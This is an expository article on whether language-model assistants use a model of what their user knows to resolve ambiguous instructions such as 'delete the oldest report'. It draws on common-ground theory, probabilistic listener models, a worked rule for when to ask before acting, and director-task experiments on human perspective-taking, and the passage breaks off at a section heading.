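# Can language models use a model of a user's knowledge when instructions are ambiguous?

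## What it means to use a user's knowledge

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People give assistants built on these models instructions such as "find that file", "move the meeting" or "fix the second paragraph". These instructions leave a lot unsaid, and human listeners fill the gaps partly from what they think the speaker knows. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether language models do this too, and whether they do it without a reminder.

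Suppose a shared folder holds three reports, dated January, March and May. A colleague added the January report, and the user doesn't know it exists. If the user tells an assistant with access to the folder to "delete the oldest report", they must mean the March one. An assistant that relies only on the file listing would delete the colleague's report instead and leave the March one in place.

"Delete the oldest report" is an ambiguous instruction because it fits more than one object or action available to whoever must carry it out. The ambiguity is easy to miss, since anyone reading the listing finds exactly one oldest file. It appears only when the reader asks which files the user is choosing among. *Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) raised the same difficulty with a wife who tells her husband that the door is open, asking which set of doors she has in mind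 and how he knows. Superlatives like "oldest" are especially prone to this ambiguity because adding one item to the set can change which item the word refers to.

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Bambini and Lecce (2025), in *At the heart of human communication*, describe the sentence's meaning as a cue to the speaker's. The sentence about the oldest report means the same thing whoever types it, but this user is referring to the March report, a fact that no dictionary or file listing contains.

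### Common ground and privileged information

*Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. If the user and the assistant have just been discussing the March and May files, both files are in their common ground. The January file is privileged information, which the listener has and the speaker lacks. According to *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981), common ground comes from belonging to the same community, being in the presence of the same things, and what people have said to each other. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how it grows as people talk, with speakers choosing their words based on the common ground so far and their partners interpreting those words based on their own beliefs about it.

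The phrase "believe they share" matters because two people can both know something without both believing they share it. In an example from Clark and Marshall, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy cinema. After Bob leaves, Ann sees a late edition that corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. If she then asks Bob whether he has seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will think of the wrong film. Suppose instead that Bob has also seen the correction, and Ann knows this, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. He will still think of the wrong film, because he assumes she has read only the early edition. Clark and Marshall show that one can keep constructing such cases indefinitely, each needing another layer of "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows".

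Nobody checks those layers one at a time. Clark counts 30 separate propositions in the first four layers for two people, and 120 for three. The way out, which Clark and Marshall take from the philosopher David Lewis, is to look for a single basis that supports all the layers together. A basis must meet three conditions:

1. Each person has reason to believe that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each of them that the other has reason to believe it too.
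3. The basis indicates to each of them the fact in question.

A conversation in which the user and the assistant went through the March and May files meets all three conditions. There is no comparable conversation about the January file, and an assistant can notice this without reasoning through many layers of beliefs about beliefs.

Noticing it is a case of perspective-taking, which means working out what another person sees or knows when it differs from what one sees or knows oneself. Psychologists divide visual perspective-taking into Level 1, understanding what another person can see, and Level 2, understanding how the same thing looks to them. In *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues*, for example, a figure on a table reads as 6 from one side and 9 from the other. The folder example instead requires understanding what the user has and has not come across.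 *No signs of automatic perspective-taking or its modulation by joint attention*, a study of toddlers, calls this "experiential perspective-taking". An assistant that deletes January makes an egocentric error, because it chooses the object that fits the instruction only from its own point of view. Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer (2014) describe the corresponding bias in people as a tendency to err "according to privileged knowledge".

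Perspective-taking is part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and to reason from them. Researchers disagree about whether interpreting a speaker always draws on theory of mind. Bambini and Lecce report positions ranging from treating the interpretation of speech as a specialised part of theory of mind to holding that the need for theory of mind varies with the situation and the people in it. The folder example shows why the dispute is hard to settle from behaviour. An assistant could choose March by following a crude rule, "consider only files this user has opened", without any notion of a mind. The rule would fail once the user mentioned that the colleague had described the January file over the phone. An assistant that tracked the user's knowledge would then count January among the files the user knows.

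### What a language model has to go on

A language model is a very large set of numbers. Developers first adjust these numbers until the model predicts well how a vast body of text continues, then adjust them further so that its continuations follow instructions. In ordinary use the numbers stay fixed, and the model receives text and extends it piece by piece. Many models write out their reasoning before the answer, called the chain of thought, and vision-language models take images as well as text. Clues about a particular user can therefore reach the model through the conversation so far and through the prompt, which is the text that the developer, the user and connected software give it (the folder listing would arrive this way). Some assistants also have a stored memory, a set of notes from earlier sessions that software inserts into the prompt. Training supplies general expectations,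 such as that people seldom mean a file they have never come across. The user's knowledge model is whatever the system infers or stores from all these sources about what its user knows and does not know.

Clark thinks chatbots can build only limited personal common ground with anyone because they have no childhood, home town or degree. In Clark's view, they also belong to no community except that of speakers of the language in use, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether a chatbot can follow talk of leptons as a colleague would. This fairly describes how a stranger approaches a chatbot, but it matters less in the folder case. A stored note that the user went through the March and May files on Tuesday can serve the same purpose as a human assistant's memory of Tuesday, provided the user expects the assistant to have it. The problem in the folder case is instead that the assistant has access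 to more than the user does.

### Four steps that can each fail

Between the clue and the right deletion lie four steps.

1. *Inference.* The assistant works out that the user does not know about the January file. The evidence might be the colleague's name beside it, an access record without the user's name, or a remark from the user that "both reports" are out of date.
2. *Retention.* The assistant keeps this available. The remark about "both reports" may have come forty messages before the instruction.
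3. *Consultation.* When the instruction arrives, the assistant brings the user's knowledge to bear on the word "oldest", though nobody has told it to.
4. *Application.* The user's knowledge changes what happens. The assistant picks March, or it puts a clarifying question to the user before acting: "Do you mean the March report? There is also one from January."

Inferences from what a person knows are less certain than they look because they depend on background assumptions. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) illustrate this in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* with a story that psychologists have told children for decades. Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out his mother moves it to a green one. Most people over the age of four or five say that he will look in the blue cupboard when he returns. But Maxi might know that his mother always keeps food in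 the green one, or the two of them might have an agreement. Storytelling conventions rule out these possibilities, but those conventions don't apply outside the story. Similarly, a user who has never opened the January file may still have heard of it. The conclusion that the user can only mean the March file therefore depends on ordinary background assumptions, and a good listener has to pick the right ones. Apperly and colleagues conclude that success at reading minds includes making attributions that other people would find plausible and appropriate.

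Application can fail even when the earlier steps succeed. An assistant might write in its chain of thought that the user has probably never seen the January file, and then delete that file because it is the oldest. Whether the assistant should delete the March file or ask the user depends on how probable each reading is, which a short calculation can show, and on how bad the wrong deletion would be.

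A failure at any of the four steps can lead the assistant to delete the January file. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the assistant lacked the clue, lost it, didn't consult it or overrode it. If the assistant can name the files the user knows about when asked directly, it probably inferred and retained that knowledge. If a reminder then makes it choose the March file instead, the assistant had failed to consult what it knew.

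### Ability, spontaneous use and automatic use

Psychologists call a direct answer to a question about what another person sees or knows a report. A correct report is evidence of ability, but it doesn't show whether the person or system will use that ability while doing something else. *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* (2010) distinguishes having a theory of mind from using it to interpret a speaker, and investigates both with the director task, in which a listener follows instructions from a speaker who cannot see some of the objects the listener sees. Apperly and colleagues complain that researchers have spent decades studying whether people have the concepts of belief and desire, and have badly neglected the use of those concepts.

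Use of another person's knowledge can be automatic or spontaneous. In *Perspective-taking is spontaneous but not automatic*, O'Grady, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) call a process automatic only if it is reflexive and nobody can inhibit it. Seeing in colour is automatic in this sense, while focusing the eyes is spontaneous because it happens as attention requires. They also require a spontaneous process to be rapid, unconscious and involuntary. These conditions are hard to apply to a language model, since there is no agreed test for whether anything in it is conscious or voluntary. For assistants, it is enough to call use spontaneous when another person's knowledge guides an interpretation or action without a request or reminder. An assistant that stops to reason in its chain of thought about what the user has seen, without being prompted to, meets this definition but may not meet the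 stricter one.

An assistant should use what the user knows when the instruction depends on it and ignore it otherwise. Suppose the user asks for the earliest date on any file in the folder, including files the user has never seen, and that date is in January. If the assistant were more likely to answer March because the user doesn't know about the January date, it would be using the user's knowledge automatically, which would be a defect.

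### What the user's knowledge cannot settle

Many instructions are unclear for reasons unrelated to who knows what. If the user says "delete the weaker report" and knows both the March and May reports well, the assistant needs the user's standards for judging them, which a complete inventory of the user's knowledge would not supply. Other instructions omit a detail. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who has an AI assistant draft a letter to the defence ministry but doesn't make clear whether the ministry should only get ready to act or go ahead. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading, and nothing in the exchange reveals that choice. Even if both parties knew exactly the same facts about the world, the assistant would still not know what the head of state wants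 done.

The same sentence can be unclear in both ways. The folder example assumes that the user has a particular document in mind. But a user enforcing a rule that the folder should never hold more than two reports might mean "whichever is oldest, I don't mind which", and then January is the right file to delete even though the user has never heard of it. The user knows the same things in both cases but has a different purpose, and if nothing in the conversation reveals that purpose, the assistant has to ask.

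A test of whether an assistant uses its user's knowledge must therefore hold the purpose and the details constant and vary only the knowledge. The assistant gets the same folder and the same instruction twice, along with a clear sign that the user has one particular document in mind. In the first version, the user has never come across the January file. In the second, the user has read all three files. An assistant that uses the user's knowledge should choose March or ask in the first version, and choose January in the second. If it chooses January both times, it is ignoring what the user knows. If it chooses March both times, it is following some other habit, perhaps avoiding a colleague's files. Asking a clarifying question both times is safer than choosing the same file both times, but it doesn't show that the assistant distinguished the two users.

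Experiments must also vary how much help the assistant gets, because "unprompted" is a matter of degree. O'Grady and colleagues sort experiments on people by whether participants must sometimes answer from another person's point of view, the instructions merely mention that point of view, or nothing draws attention to it. In the folder example, the most helpful version mixes in direct questions about what the user knows. A less helpful version includes a general remark that users may not have seen every file. The least helpful version leaves the access record in the file listing, alongside the file sizes, and gives the instruction without comment. The experiment should test whether the assistant's choice of file follows the user's knowledge in the least helpful version, and how much worse it does there than when asked directly what the user knows.

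## How knowledge of the speaker should change an interpretation

The folder test has a clear answer only because it specifies what the user knows. A working assistant has only clues, and must use them to judge how likely each reading is and whether the more likely one is safe to act on. Probability theory offers a way to make both judgements, and psychologists have used the same ideas to model human listeners.

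### A listener who reasons about the speaker

In the rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, a listener considers what a sensible speaker would have said to convey each possible meaning, and favours the meanings for which the speaker's actual words would have been a good choice. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to pick out one of them and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose the speaker says "square".

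1. A literal listener knows only which words are true of which objects, and so gives the blue square and the green square a probability of 1/2 each.
2. A speaker chooses words by imagining that literal listener. For the green square, "green" always works and "square" works half the time. A speaker who picks words in proportion to their chance of working says "green" two times in three and "square" one time in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so the speaker says each half the time.
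3. A second listener reasons about that speaker. "Square" had a chance of 1/2 if the speaker meant the blue square and 1/3 if the speaker meant the green one, which gives the blue square 3/5 and the green square 2/5.

The second listener leans towards the blue square because a speaker who meant the green one had a better word available. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, write the three layers like this:

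L0(o | u, C) ∝ true(u, o) × P(o)

S1(u | o, C) ∝ exp[α log L0(o | u, C) − cost(u)]

L1(o | u, C) ∝ S1(u | o, C) × P(o)

Here o is an object, u an utterance and C the set of candidate objects. P(o) is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the speaker means o, and "∝" means that the values must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number α sets how strictly the speaker prefers effective words, and cost(u) is the effort of saying them. The example above has α = 1, the same cost(u) for every utterance and the same P(o) for every object.

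The speaker's knowledge affects the interpretation by determining which objects are in C. Suppose a screen hides the blue square from the speaker. The listener removes it from C, so "square" fits only the green square, which the listener chooses with probability 1. A listener who left all three objects in C would have chosen the blue square.

Taking January out of C rules it out as "the oldest report" and also makes March the oldest report left. People seem to need help with this second consequence. Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020), in *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, gave listeners in a director task different introductory examples. Listeners did better after an example showing which object the speaker must mean, but an example showing only that she could not mean the hidden object had no significant effect.

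### How far listeners restrict the candidates

Psychologists disagree about what listeners actually put into C. On the oldest account, which Clark and Carlson set out in 1981, listeners consider only what is in common ground. The January file is not, so a listener should settle on the March file as quickly as if the January file did not exist.

Keysar and colleagues proposed in 2000 that listeners first interpret words from their own point of view, then use common ground to correct that interpretation. On this account, the listener thinks of January first. Correction takes effort, so a hurried or distracted listener should make more egocentric errors.

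Heller, Parisien and Stevenson, in *Perspective-taking behavior as the probabilistic weighing of multiple domains* (2016), proposed that listeners use both sets of objects at once:

P(meaning | words) = w P(meaning | words, shared objects) + (1 − w) P(meaning | words, all objects)

Setting w = 1 restricts the interpretation fully to common ground, and w = 0 gives a purely egocentric reading. With any value in between, both files are candidates from the start. *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production* (Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller, 2016) reproduces the original formula, which puts its weight α on the listener's own view, so α corresponds to 1 − w. Within each set, the formula multiplies the probability that the speaker would use these words for an object by the prior probability that the speaker would refer to that object.

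Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, estimated how much weight people give to their own view and to their partner's, using 76 pairs who took turns directing each other to pictures on a screen. Speakers used a size word, as in "the big banana", on 98% of trials when both people could see a second banana of another size, and on 8% when there was only one banana. When only the speaker could see the second banana, they used one on 66% of trials. Solving 0.66 = a × 0.98 + (1 − a) × 0.08 gives a = 0.64 as the weight on the speaker's own view. Listeners' eye movements gave a weight of 0.27 on their own view, and so w = 0.73 on the speaker's. Both speakers and listeners relied more on their partner's view in the second half of the session. The listeners' weight is less certain than the speakers', because it assumes that the share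 of looks an object receives equals the probability that the listener thinks the speaker means that object. Ryskin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to link looks to interpretations.

A weight below 1 is also hard to interpret, because two kinds of listener could produce it. One is a rational listener who isn't sure whether the speaker knows about January. This listener should compute this kind of sum, with w equal to the probability that the speaker doesn't know, assuming that informed and uninformed speakers are equally likely to use these words. The other is certain that the speaker doesn't know but can't fully ignore January, which is an egocentric bias. Stronger evidence that the speaker doesn't know would distinguish the two, because the rational listener's w should move towards 1 and the biased listener's should stay below it.

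Hawkins and colleagues argue that some bias towards one's own view may be worth having. In their model, attending to the speaker's view improves a listener's accuracy but takes effort, so the listener chooses the weight on that view, w, to maximise expected accuracy minus β × w. When β is 0, full attention is best. In their simulation with β = 0.1, the best weight on the partner's view was 0.55 for listeners and 0.33 for speakers. Listeners can put in less effort because speakers give extra detail. In an experiment with 83 pairs, speakers who knew that curtains hid part of the grid from them typed 1.25 more words on average, even when the shape alone picked out the target among the objects they could see.

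*Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension* (Barr, Sirniö and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that none of these accounts predicted. A speaker looked at a screen of pictures, prepared a description such as "the large bone", and turned away. The listener then saw one picture change before the speaker spoke. When a display has only one pair of pictures that differ in size, a listener can identify the target from the word "large", before hearing the noun. The experimenters varied the number of such pairs separately for the speaker's display and the listener's. Under full restriction, only the speaker's display should affect the listener's speed, and under a purely egocentric reading, only the listener's should. If listeners mix the two, their speed should be intermediate when the displays differ in the number of pairs.

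In the second experiment, listeners took longer on average when the displays differed (1,075 or 1,088 milliseconds) than when both had one pair (963) or both had two (1,034). Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners either postponed their guess when they noticed the conflict or could hold only one view in mind at a time. The speaker in this experiment had an outdated belief, whereas the user in the folder example lacks a fact, so the result applies more directly to a user who remembers a file that a colleague has since replaced.

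### Whether to act or ask

An assistant needs more than the probability of each reading to decide what to do. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance, given the evidence, that the user knows about the January file. (All the numbers in these folder calculations are invented for illustration.) Deleting the March file is then wrong with probability 0.2, since a user who knows about the January file would mean that one.

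Let a wrong deletion cost 50 and a clarifying question cost 1, in the same arbitrary units, and assume that the user answers the question correctly. Acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the assistant should ask. If the folder has a recycle bin and a wrong deletion costs only 2, the expected loss is 0.4 and the assistant should delete March without asking. In general:

ask if (probability of error) × (loss from error) > (cost of asking)

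The assistant should therefore ask whenever the probability of error exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from a mistake. That threshold is 0.02 for the permanent deletion and 0.5 for the recoverable one. With two candidate files, the assistant never needs to ask before a recoverable deletion, because the more likely file is wrong at most half the time. Better information about the user would still help it choose between the files. A fuller calculation would give the two mistakes different losses, because deleting January by mistake destroys a colleague's work. The discussion of assistants at work describes systems that developers have built to use probabilities this way.

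The rule can also make egocentric bias show up as needless questions instead of wrong deletions. Suppose the access record is good enough that the true chance of the user knowing about January is only 0.01. With a loss of 50, deleting March has an expected loss of 0.5, so the assistant should delete it. An assistant that gives a weight of 0.27 to its own view, as Ryskin's listeners did, would put the chance that the user means January at about 0.28 and the expected loss at about 14, so it would ask a needless question. An evaluation that counted only wrong deletions would miss this bias, because a cautious assistant can be quite egocentric and still never delete the wrong file.

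### Words as evidence of what the speaker knows

So far the user's knowledge has helped the assistant interpret the words. The words can also tell the assistant what the user knows. Suppose the user mentions "the January report" in passing. Say that a user who knows about the file would mention it with probability 0.5, and one who doesn't with probability 0.01, perhaps guessing from the dates that reports come out every other month. Bayes' rule then gives:

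P(knows | words) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.1 / 0.108 ≈ 0.93

If the same user now says "delete the oldest report", they more likely mean the January file. The probability that deleting it would be wrong is about 0.07. If the deletion is permanent, the expected loss is 3.7, so the assistant should still ask. If deleted files go to a recycle bin, the assistant should delete the January file without asking.

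Subtler word choices are also evidence of what a user knows. Careful writers use "older" for two things and "oldest" for three or more, but many people say "oldest" for two. Suppose that a user who knows only about March and May says "oldest" with probability 0.6 and "older" with probability 0.4, while a user who knows about all three months says "oldest" with probability 0.9 and "older" with probability 0.02. If the user says "oldest", the probability that they know about January rises from 0.2 to about 0.27. If they say "older", it falls to about 0.01, which is below the threshold for asking even when the deletion is permanent.

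People draw inferences like these. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger, in *A new Director task*, describe a listener who sees an orange fish and a blue one, but the blue fish is in a cell that the speaker supposedly can't see into. The speaker asks for "the orange fish". She wouldn't need to mention the colour if she saw only one fish, which suggests that she can see both. In their experiment, 16 participants (76%) came to suspect that the speaker sometimes knew what was in the hidden cell. They were right, because the experimenters had secretly moved the speaker's blind spot.

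*Joint inferences of speakers' beliefs and referents based on how they speak* (Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger, 2018) models this reasoning. The listener uses an utterance u to jointly infer the speaker's beliefs b about which objects are there, the target t, and her tendency r to add unnecessary adjectives.

P(b, t, r | u) ∝ P(u | b, t, r) × P(t | b) × P(b) × P(r)

The term P(t | b) is zero for any object the speaker doesn't know about, so her beliefs restrict the candidates as C did above. But the listener now infers those beliefs from what she says.

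In a test of the model, 60 people saw pairs of displays, each with four shapes and an instruction from a virtual speaker. The speaker could not see one corner, the same in both displays, and participants had to work out which corner it was and which shapes she meant. In one trial she asked for "the circle" when the left display had circles at the bottom left and the top right. Her instruction for the right display included a colour word she needed only if she could see its bottom left corner. Participants concluded that she could see the bottom left but not the top right, and so meant the bottom left circle. An assistant could similarly use a remark about "both reports" to infer what a user knows and interpret a later instruction.

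The model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with people's judgements about the blind spot and at 0.99 with their judgements about which shape the speaker meant. The researchers then altered the model so that it could infer almost nothing from whether the speaker used an adjective. The correlation for blind spots fell to 0.55, while the one for shapes stayed at 0.99, largely because most instructions fitted only one shape. A system can therefore pick the right object nearly every time while missing much of what can be inferred about the speaker from the wording.

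Extra words are weak evidence on their own, though. A speaker who says "the orange fish" may know about the blue one, may suspect that the hidden cell holds another fish, like the speakers who typed more when curtains hid part of the grid, or may just like to mention colours. In *When redundancy is useful*, Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) note that speakers routinely give more detail than necessary, and they model this as a reasonable trade-off between effort and informativeness. A listener therefore needs some idea of how this particular speaker usually talks, which r represents in the model. For example, if a user always gives full file names, one more full name says little about what the user knows.

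### Which behaviours separate the accounts

Most tests of perspective-taking record which object the listener chooses. A crude rule like "consider only files this user has opened" can produce the right choice there too, since it is enough to ignore every object in a hidden cell. Seghi, Friedrich and colleagues, in *A Dual-Route RSA Model of Pragmatic Inference*, build this possibility into a model with two routes:

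P(object | words) = (1 − ρ) P_filter(object | words, blind spot) + ρ P_mind(object | words)

In the filtering route, the listener removes the objects hidden from the speaker and reads the words literally against the rest. In the mind-reasoning route, the listener considers each possible blind spot, works out what a cooperative speaker with that blind spot would have said, and infers the target and the blind spot together. The weight ρ is a person's tendency to take the mind-reasoning route. Seghi and colleagues assume that it depends on the person and on earlier practice. Both routes take account of what the speaker can see, and both should lead to the same choice. Heller, Parisien and Stevenson use a similar formula, but theirs combines an interpretation based on the shared objects with one based on all the objects, so it allows egocentric errors.

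Seghi and colleagues therefore propose to look for other signs. One group of participants would practise with the speaker's blind spot marked in grey, and another would work it out from her instructions. Both groups would then do the same test with the blind spot marked. In some trials, a needless colour word would suggest that the marking is wrong. Seghi and colleagues predict that the group that worked out the blind spot in practice will slow down more on those trials and report more suspicion afterwards.

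The table applies the accounts to the folder, with strong evidence that the user doesn't know about January.

| Account | File chosen | How the reading develops | Effect of a casual mention of "the January report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restriction | March | March from the start | January becomes a candidate once common ground includes it |
| Egocentric first, then corrected | March with enough time and effort, otherwise January | January, then March | Correction towards March should stop |
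| Weighted mixture | Depends on w and on how the listener turns probabilities into a choice | Both files in play throughout | None, unless something changes the sets or w |
| Filtering | March | March from the start | None while the filter stays fixed |
| Reasoning about the user's mind | March | March, perhaps more slowly | The user probably knows about January, so the reading changes |

A single correct deletion is consistent with every row. Repeating the test many times doesn't always help, because a listener with w = 0.73 who always takes the likelier file will choose March every time, as full restriction predicts. An experimenter can detect the mixture only if the listener sometimes takes the less likely file or if the probabilities themselves can be measured. Researchers estimate people's probabilities from eye movements. A language model computes a probability for each possible continuation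 of its text, so an experimenter with access to those numbers can compare the probabilities of "January" and "March" directly.

Changing the evidence in small steps is more informative. An access record might show that the user opened the folder before the January file arrived, after it arrived, or after it arrived and for long enough to read the whole listing. An assistant that reasons about the user's knowledge should become less confident at each step that the user means the March file and, if deletion is permanent, should ask more often. An assistant that follows the crude rule about opened files would be equally confident in all three cases, because the user never opened the January file.

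## Experiments on human listeners

Psychologists have mainly used the director task to study how people take account of what a speaker knows. The task poses the folder problem with objects on a shelf. Adults easily understand the setup but still choose the wrong object on anywhere from 5% to more than half of critical trials. Much of the research is about why the error rate varies so widely.

### How the director task works

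Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, set the task up like this:

1. A grid of 16 slots stands on a table between two people. The listener can see into every slot, but closed backs stop the director, who sits on the far side, from seeing into a few of them.
2. The director has a photograph of how the objects should end up and tells the listener what to move. The photograph shows the same slots blocked, so only objects that both people can see belong to the game. The director is really a research assistant following a script, though the listener believes that chance decided who would play which part.
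3. Among the ordinary instructions comes a critical one. The grid holds three candles, and the smallest stands in a blocked slot. The director says "put the small candle above it", meaning the smaller of the two candles on view from the far side. From the listener's side, the hidden candle fits the words best.
4. On control trials, a small toy monkey takes the place of the smallest candle. The words and the correct candle stay the same, and nothing in the blocked slots competes with it.

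A listener who reaches for the hidden candle makes an egocentric error. Eye movements can reveal milder interference, because people usually look at an object before they reach for it. Keysar and colleagues recorded where listeners looked from the start of the words "small candle" until their last look at the correct candle before reaching. Comparing critical trials with control trials corrects for looks that any object in that slot would attract.

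Twenty adults took part in the first experiment. They reached for the hidden object on 23% of critical trials and never reached for its replacement on control trials. They caught themselves in about a quarter of those reaches and picked up and moved the hidden object in the rest. They looked at the blocked slot for an average of 420 milliseconds when it held the hidden object and 178 milliseconds when it held the replacement. The hidden object also raised the median time to settle on the correct object from 2,067 to 2,767 milliseconds.

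The looks could also be explained by listeners comparing the candles' sizes to decide which one counted as small, since looking at a toy monkey would not help with that. The reaches are harder to explain away, unless listeners had lost track of which slots were blocked. To guard against this, Keysar and colleagues had each listener in the first experiment swap roles with the director for one practice trial. In the second experiment, with 40 adults, they kept the same slots blocked throughout and had listeners put the hidden objects into them before the instructions began. These listeners still reached for the hidden object on 20% of critical trials.

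Keysar, Lin and Barr tried again in 2003 to make the director's ignorance obvious to listeners. As Wang and colleagues recount, listeners hid the rival object in an opaque bag themselves and swapped roles with the director during practice. In one version, the director had a false belief about what was in the bag. None of these measures made listeners better at using the director's perspective, and they were about as egocentric when the director had a false belief about the bag's contents as when she didn't know what was in it. The equivalent in the folder example would be a human assistant who files the colleague's January report out of the user's sight, then deletes it a minute later when the user asks them to delete the oldest report.

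### Designs that find early use of common ground

In all these experiments, the object hidden from the speaker fitted the words better than the correct one did. For example, "small" best describes the smallest of three candles, so from the listener's own view the wrong candle is clearly the better match. Psychologists who made the hidden object fit no better than the correct one found that listeners used common ground almost at once.

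Nadig and Sedivy (2002) tested children aged five and six. A child might see two identically named objects, such as two glasses, when the adult asking for "the glass" could see only one. From early in the instruction, the children looked more at the glass the adult could see. When the adult could see both, the children wavered between them. Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) gave adults a similar problem with identical shapes, one of which only the listener knew about. From the first moments, the adults looked more at the shape both people knew about, but they still looked at the secret one more than at shapes that didn't fit the instruction.

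In Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), the hidden object helped listeners identify the target instead of competing with it. Suppose a listener sees a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box, and the director asks for "the big duck". If the director can see all four, "big" could refer to either the big duck or the big box. If she cannot see the small box, she has no reason to call the other box big, so "big" already indicates the duck. Listeners looked towards the duck sooner in that case, before the noun had made the target clear.

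These results show that listeners can use common ground quickly, but they are also compatible with many egocentric errors in the candle design. If listeners weigh both views, as the mixture account proposes, the probability that they choose a hidden object depends on how well it fits the instruction. A listener who gives their own view a weight of 0.27 would choose the hidden candle with probability 0.27, but would choose a hidden glass that fits no better than the visible one with probability of only about 0.14. Keysar and colleagues say that their data cannot distinguish a listener who ignores common ground at first from one who is partly constrained by it. "Delete the oldest report" resembles the candle design, since January fits "oldest" better than March does from the assistant's side.

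Barr argued in 2008 that the early effects reflect anticipation. He proposed that listeners expect the speaker to mention shared objects and attend to those in advance, but don't combine that expectation with the words when they hear them. The second experiment by Keysar and colleagues gives this some support. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, listeners looked at shared objects more often than at hidden ones (0.18 fixations against 0.05), but still considered the hidden object when they heard the description. Heller's result seems to count against Barr, because knowing what the director could see changed how listeners interpreted the word "big". But it isn't conclusive, because a listener who had stopped attending to the hidden box before the instruction would also have noticed only one pair that differed in size.

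Tanenhaus co-wrote two of the studies that found early use of common ground, but in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing* he calls the evidence for egocentric behaviour striking. He says the egocentric view is appealing because tracking what is shared and what is private seems to require too much computation and memory for the speed of conversation.

### Age, and a rule in place of the director

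Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004) tracked the eye movements of children and adults in a director task. Both groups were equally quick to look at the object that matched the instruction from their own perspective, but adults were quicker to move on to the correct one. The researchers concluded that as people grow up, they get better at correcting their egocentric first interpretation but still make it.

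This is hard to reconcile with Nadig and Sedivy's experiment, in which young children favoured the right glass from early on. The hidden objects in the two studies differed in how well they fitted the words, so the disagreement may have little to do with age. Memory also affects how children perform. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao, Wang and Apperly (2018) in which children of eight and ten made more egocentric errors when they had to remember which objects the director could see. The usual task doesn't require this, because the closed slots stay in view. An assistant relying on a remark from forty messages earlier is in a situation closer to that of the children who had to remember.

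Children could also do worse because they find it hard to ignore a tempting object, whatever the reason for ignoring it. Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010) tested this with a computer version of the task for girls and women from age 7 to adulthood. In one condition, participants followed a director who could not see into some slots. In the other, there was no director, and participants had to ignore every object in a slot with a grey background. In this second condition, they still had to search the shelves, understand words like "small" and leave the tempting object alone, but they didn't have to work out what anyone could see or what followed from it.

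Accuracy improved in both conditions from childhood to the mid-teens. The 14- to 17-year-olds did as well as adults when following the rule, but made more errors than adults when following the director. A general difficulty with ignoring tempting objects would have caused extra errors in both conditions, so some ability specific to following the director was still improving in late adolescence. Because the participants were all female and each age group consisted of different people, the study is weaker evidence of how any one person develops.

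*Why are there limits on theory of mind use?* reports the same contrast in adults, who made more errors when they had to follow the speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule. In two further experiments, having to switch between perspectives did not increase errors. The paper concludes that adults switch perspectives efficiently but are inefficient at using what another person knows to interpret what that person says. Wang and colleagues also cite Legg and colleagues (2017), who found that listeners made no more errors when they had to work out how an object looked to the director than when they only had to work out whether she could see it. If inferring her view were the main obstacle, the harder inference should have produced more errors.

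However, the rule "ignore the grey slots" is more specific than the instruction to "take the director's perspective into account", which participants have to work out how to follow. Some of the extra errors might therefore come from the vagueness of that instruction.

### What a worked example changes

Wang and colleagues told all participants that the director could not see into certain slots, did not know what was in them and could not ask for those objects. All participants also saw a picture of the shelf from her side. The groups differed only in what the experimenter said about one sample instruction, to move "the short torch", when the shortest torch was in a slot she could not see into. Participants then had four seconds to respond to each instruction, and only their first mouse click counted.

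| What the experimenter said about the sample instruction | Egocentric errors, first experiment (68 people) | Egocentric errors, second experiment (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the director's perspective | 56% | 38% |
| She cannot mean the shortest torch | not tested | 21% |
| She must mean the middle torch | not tested | 13% |
| Both of the above points about the torches | 5% | 9% |

A few seconds of explanation removed most of the errors, even though it gave listeners no new information about what the director could see. They had not been drawing the conclusion from what they already knew. The example gave them a pattern to follow for consultation and application, the last two of the four steps an assistant needs.

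The middle rows give the numbers behind Wang's finding that telling people which torch the director must mean had a significant effect, but telling them she could not mean the shortest torch did not. The statistical comparison favoured a model without the second effect by about 28 to 1. However, errors fell from 38% to 21% in the group told only that she could not mean the shortest torch, and individuals varied too widely for 100 people split into four groups to measure the effect precisely. It is therefore too early to conclude that warning people off the wrong object is useless.

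Listeners seem to make errors even after they understand the task, which suggests that clearer instructions did not help simply by telling people what the task was. In the first experiment, listeners without the worked example took 4.6 critical trials on average to make their first correct choice, then chose the hidden object on 51% of the trials that followed. Some of those first correct choices may have been luck, since there were only two plausible objects to click on. But listeners who had received the full example also made a few errors after their first correct choice.

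### The objection that the task measures attention

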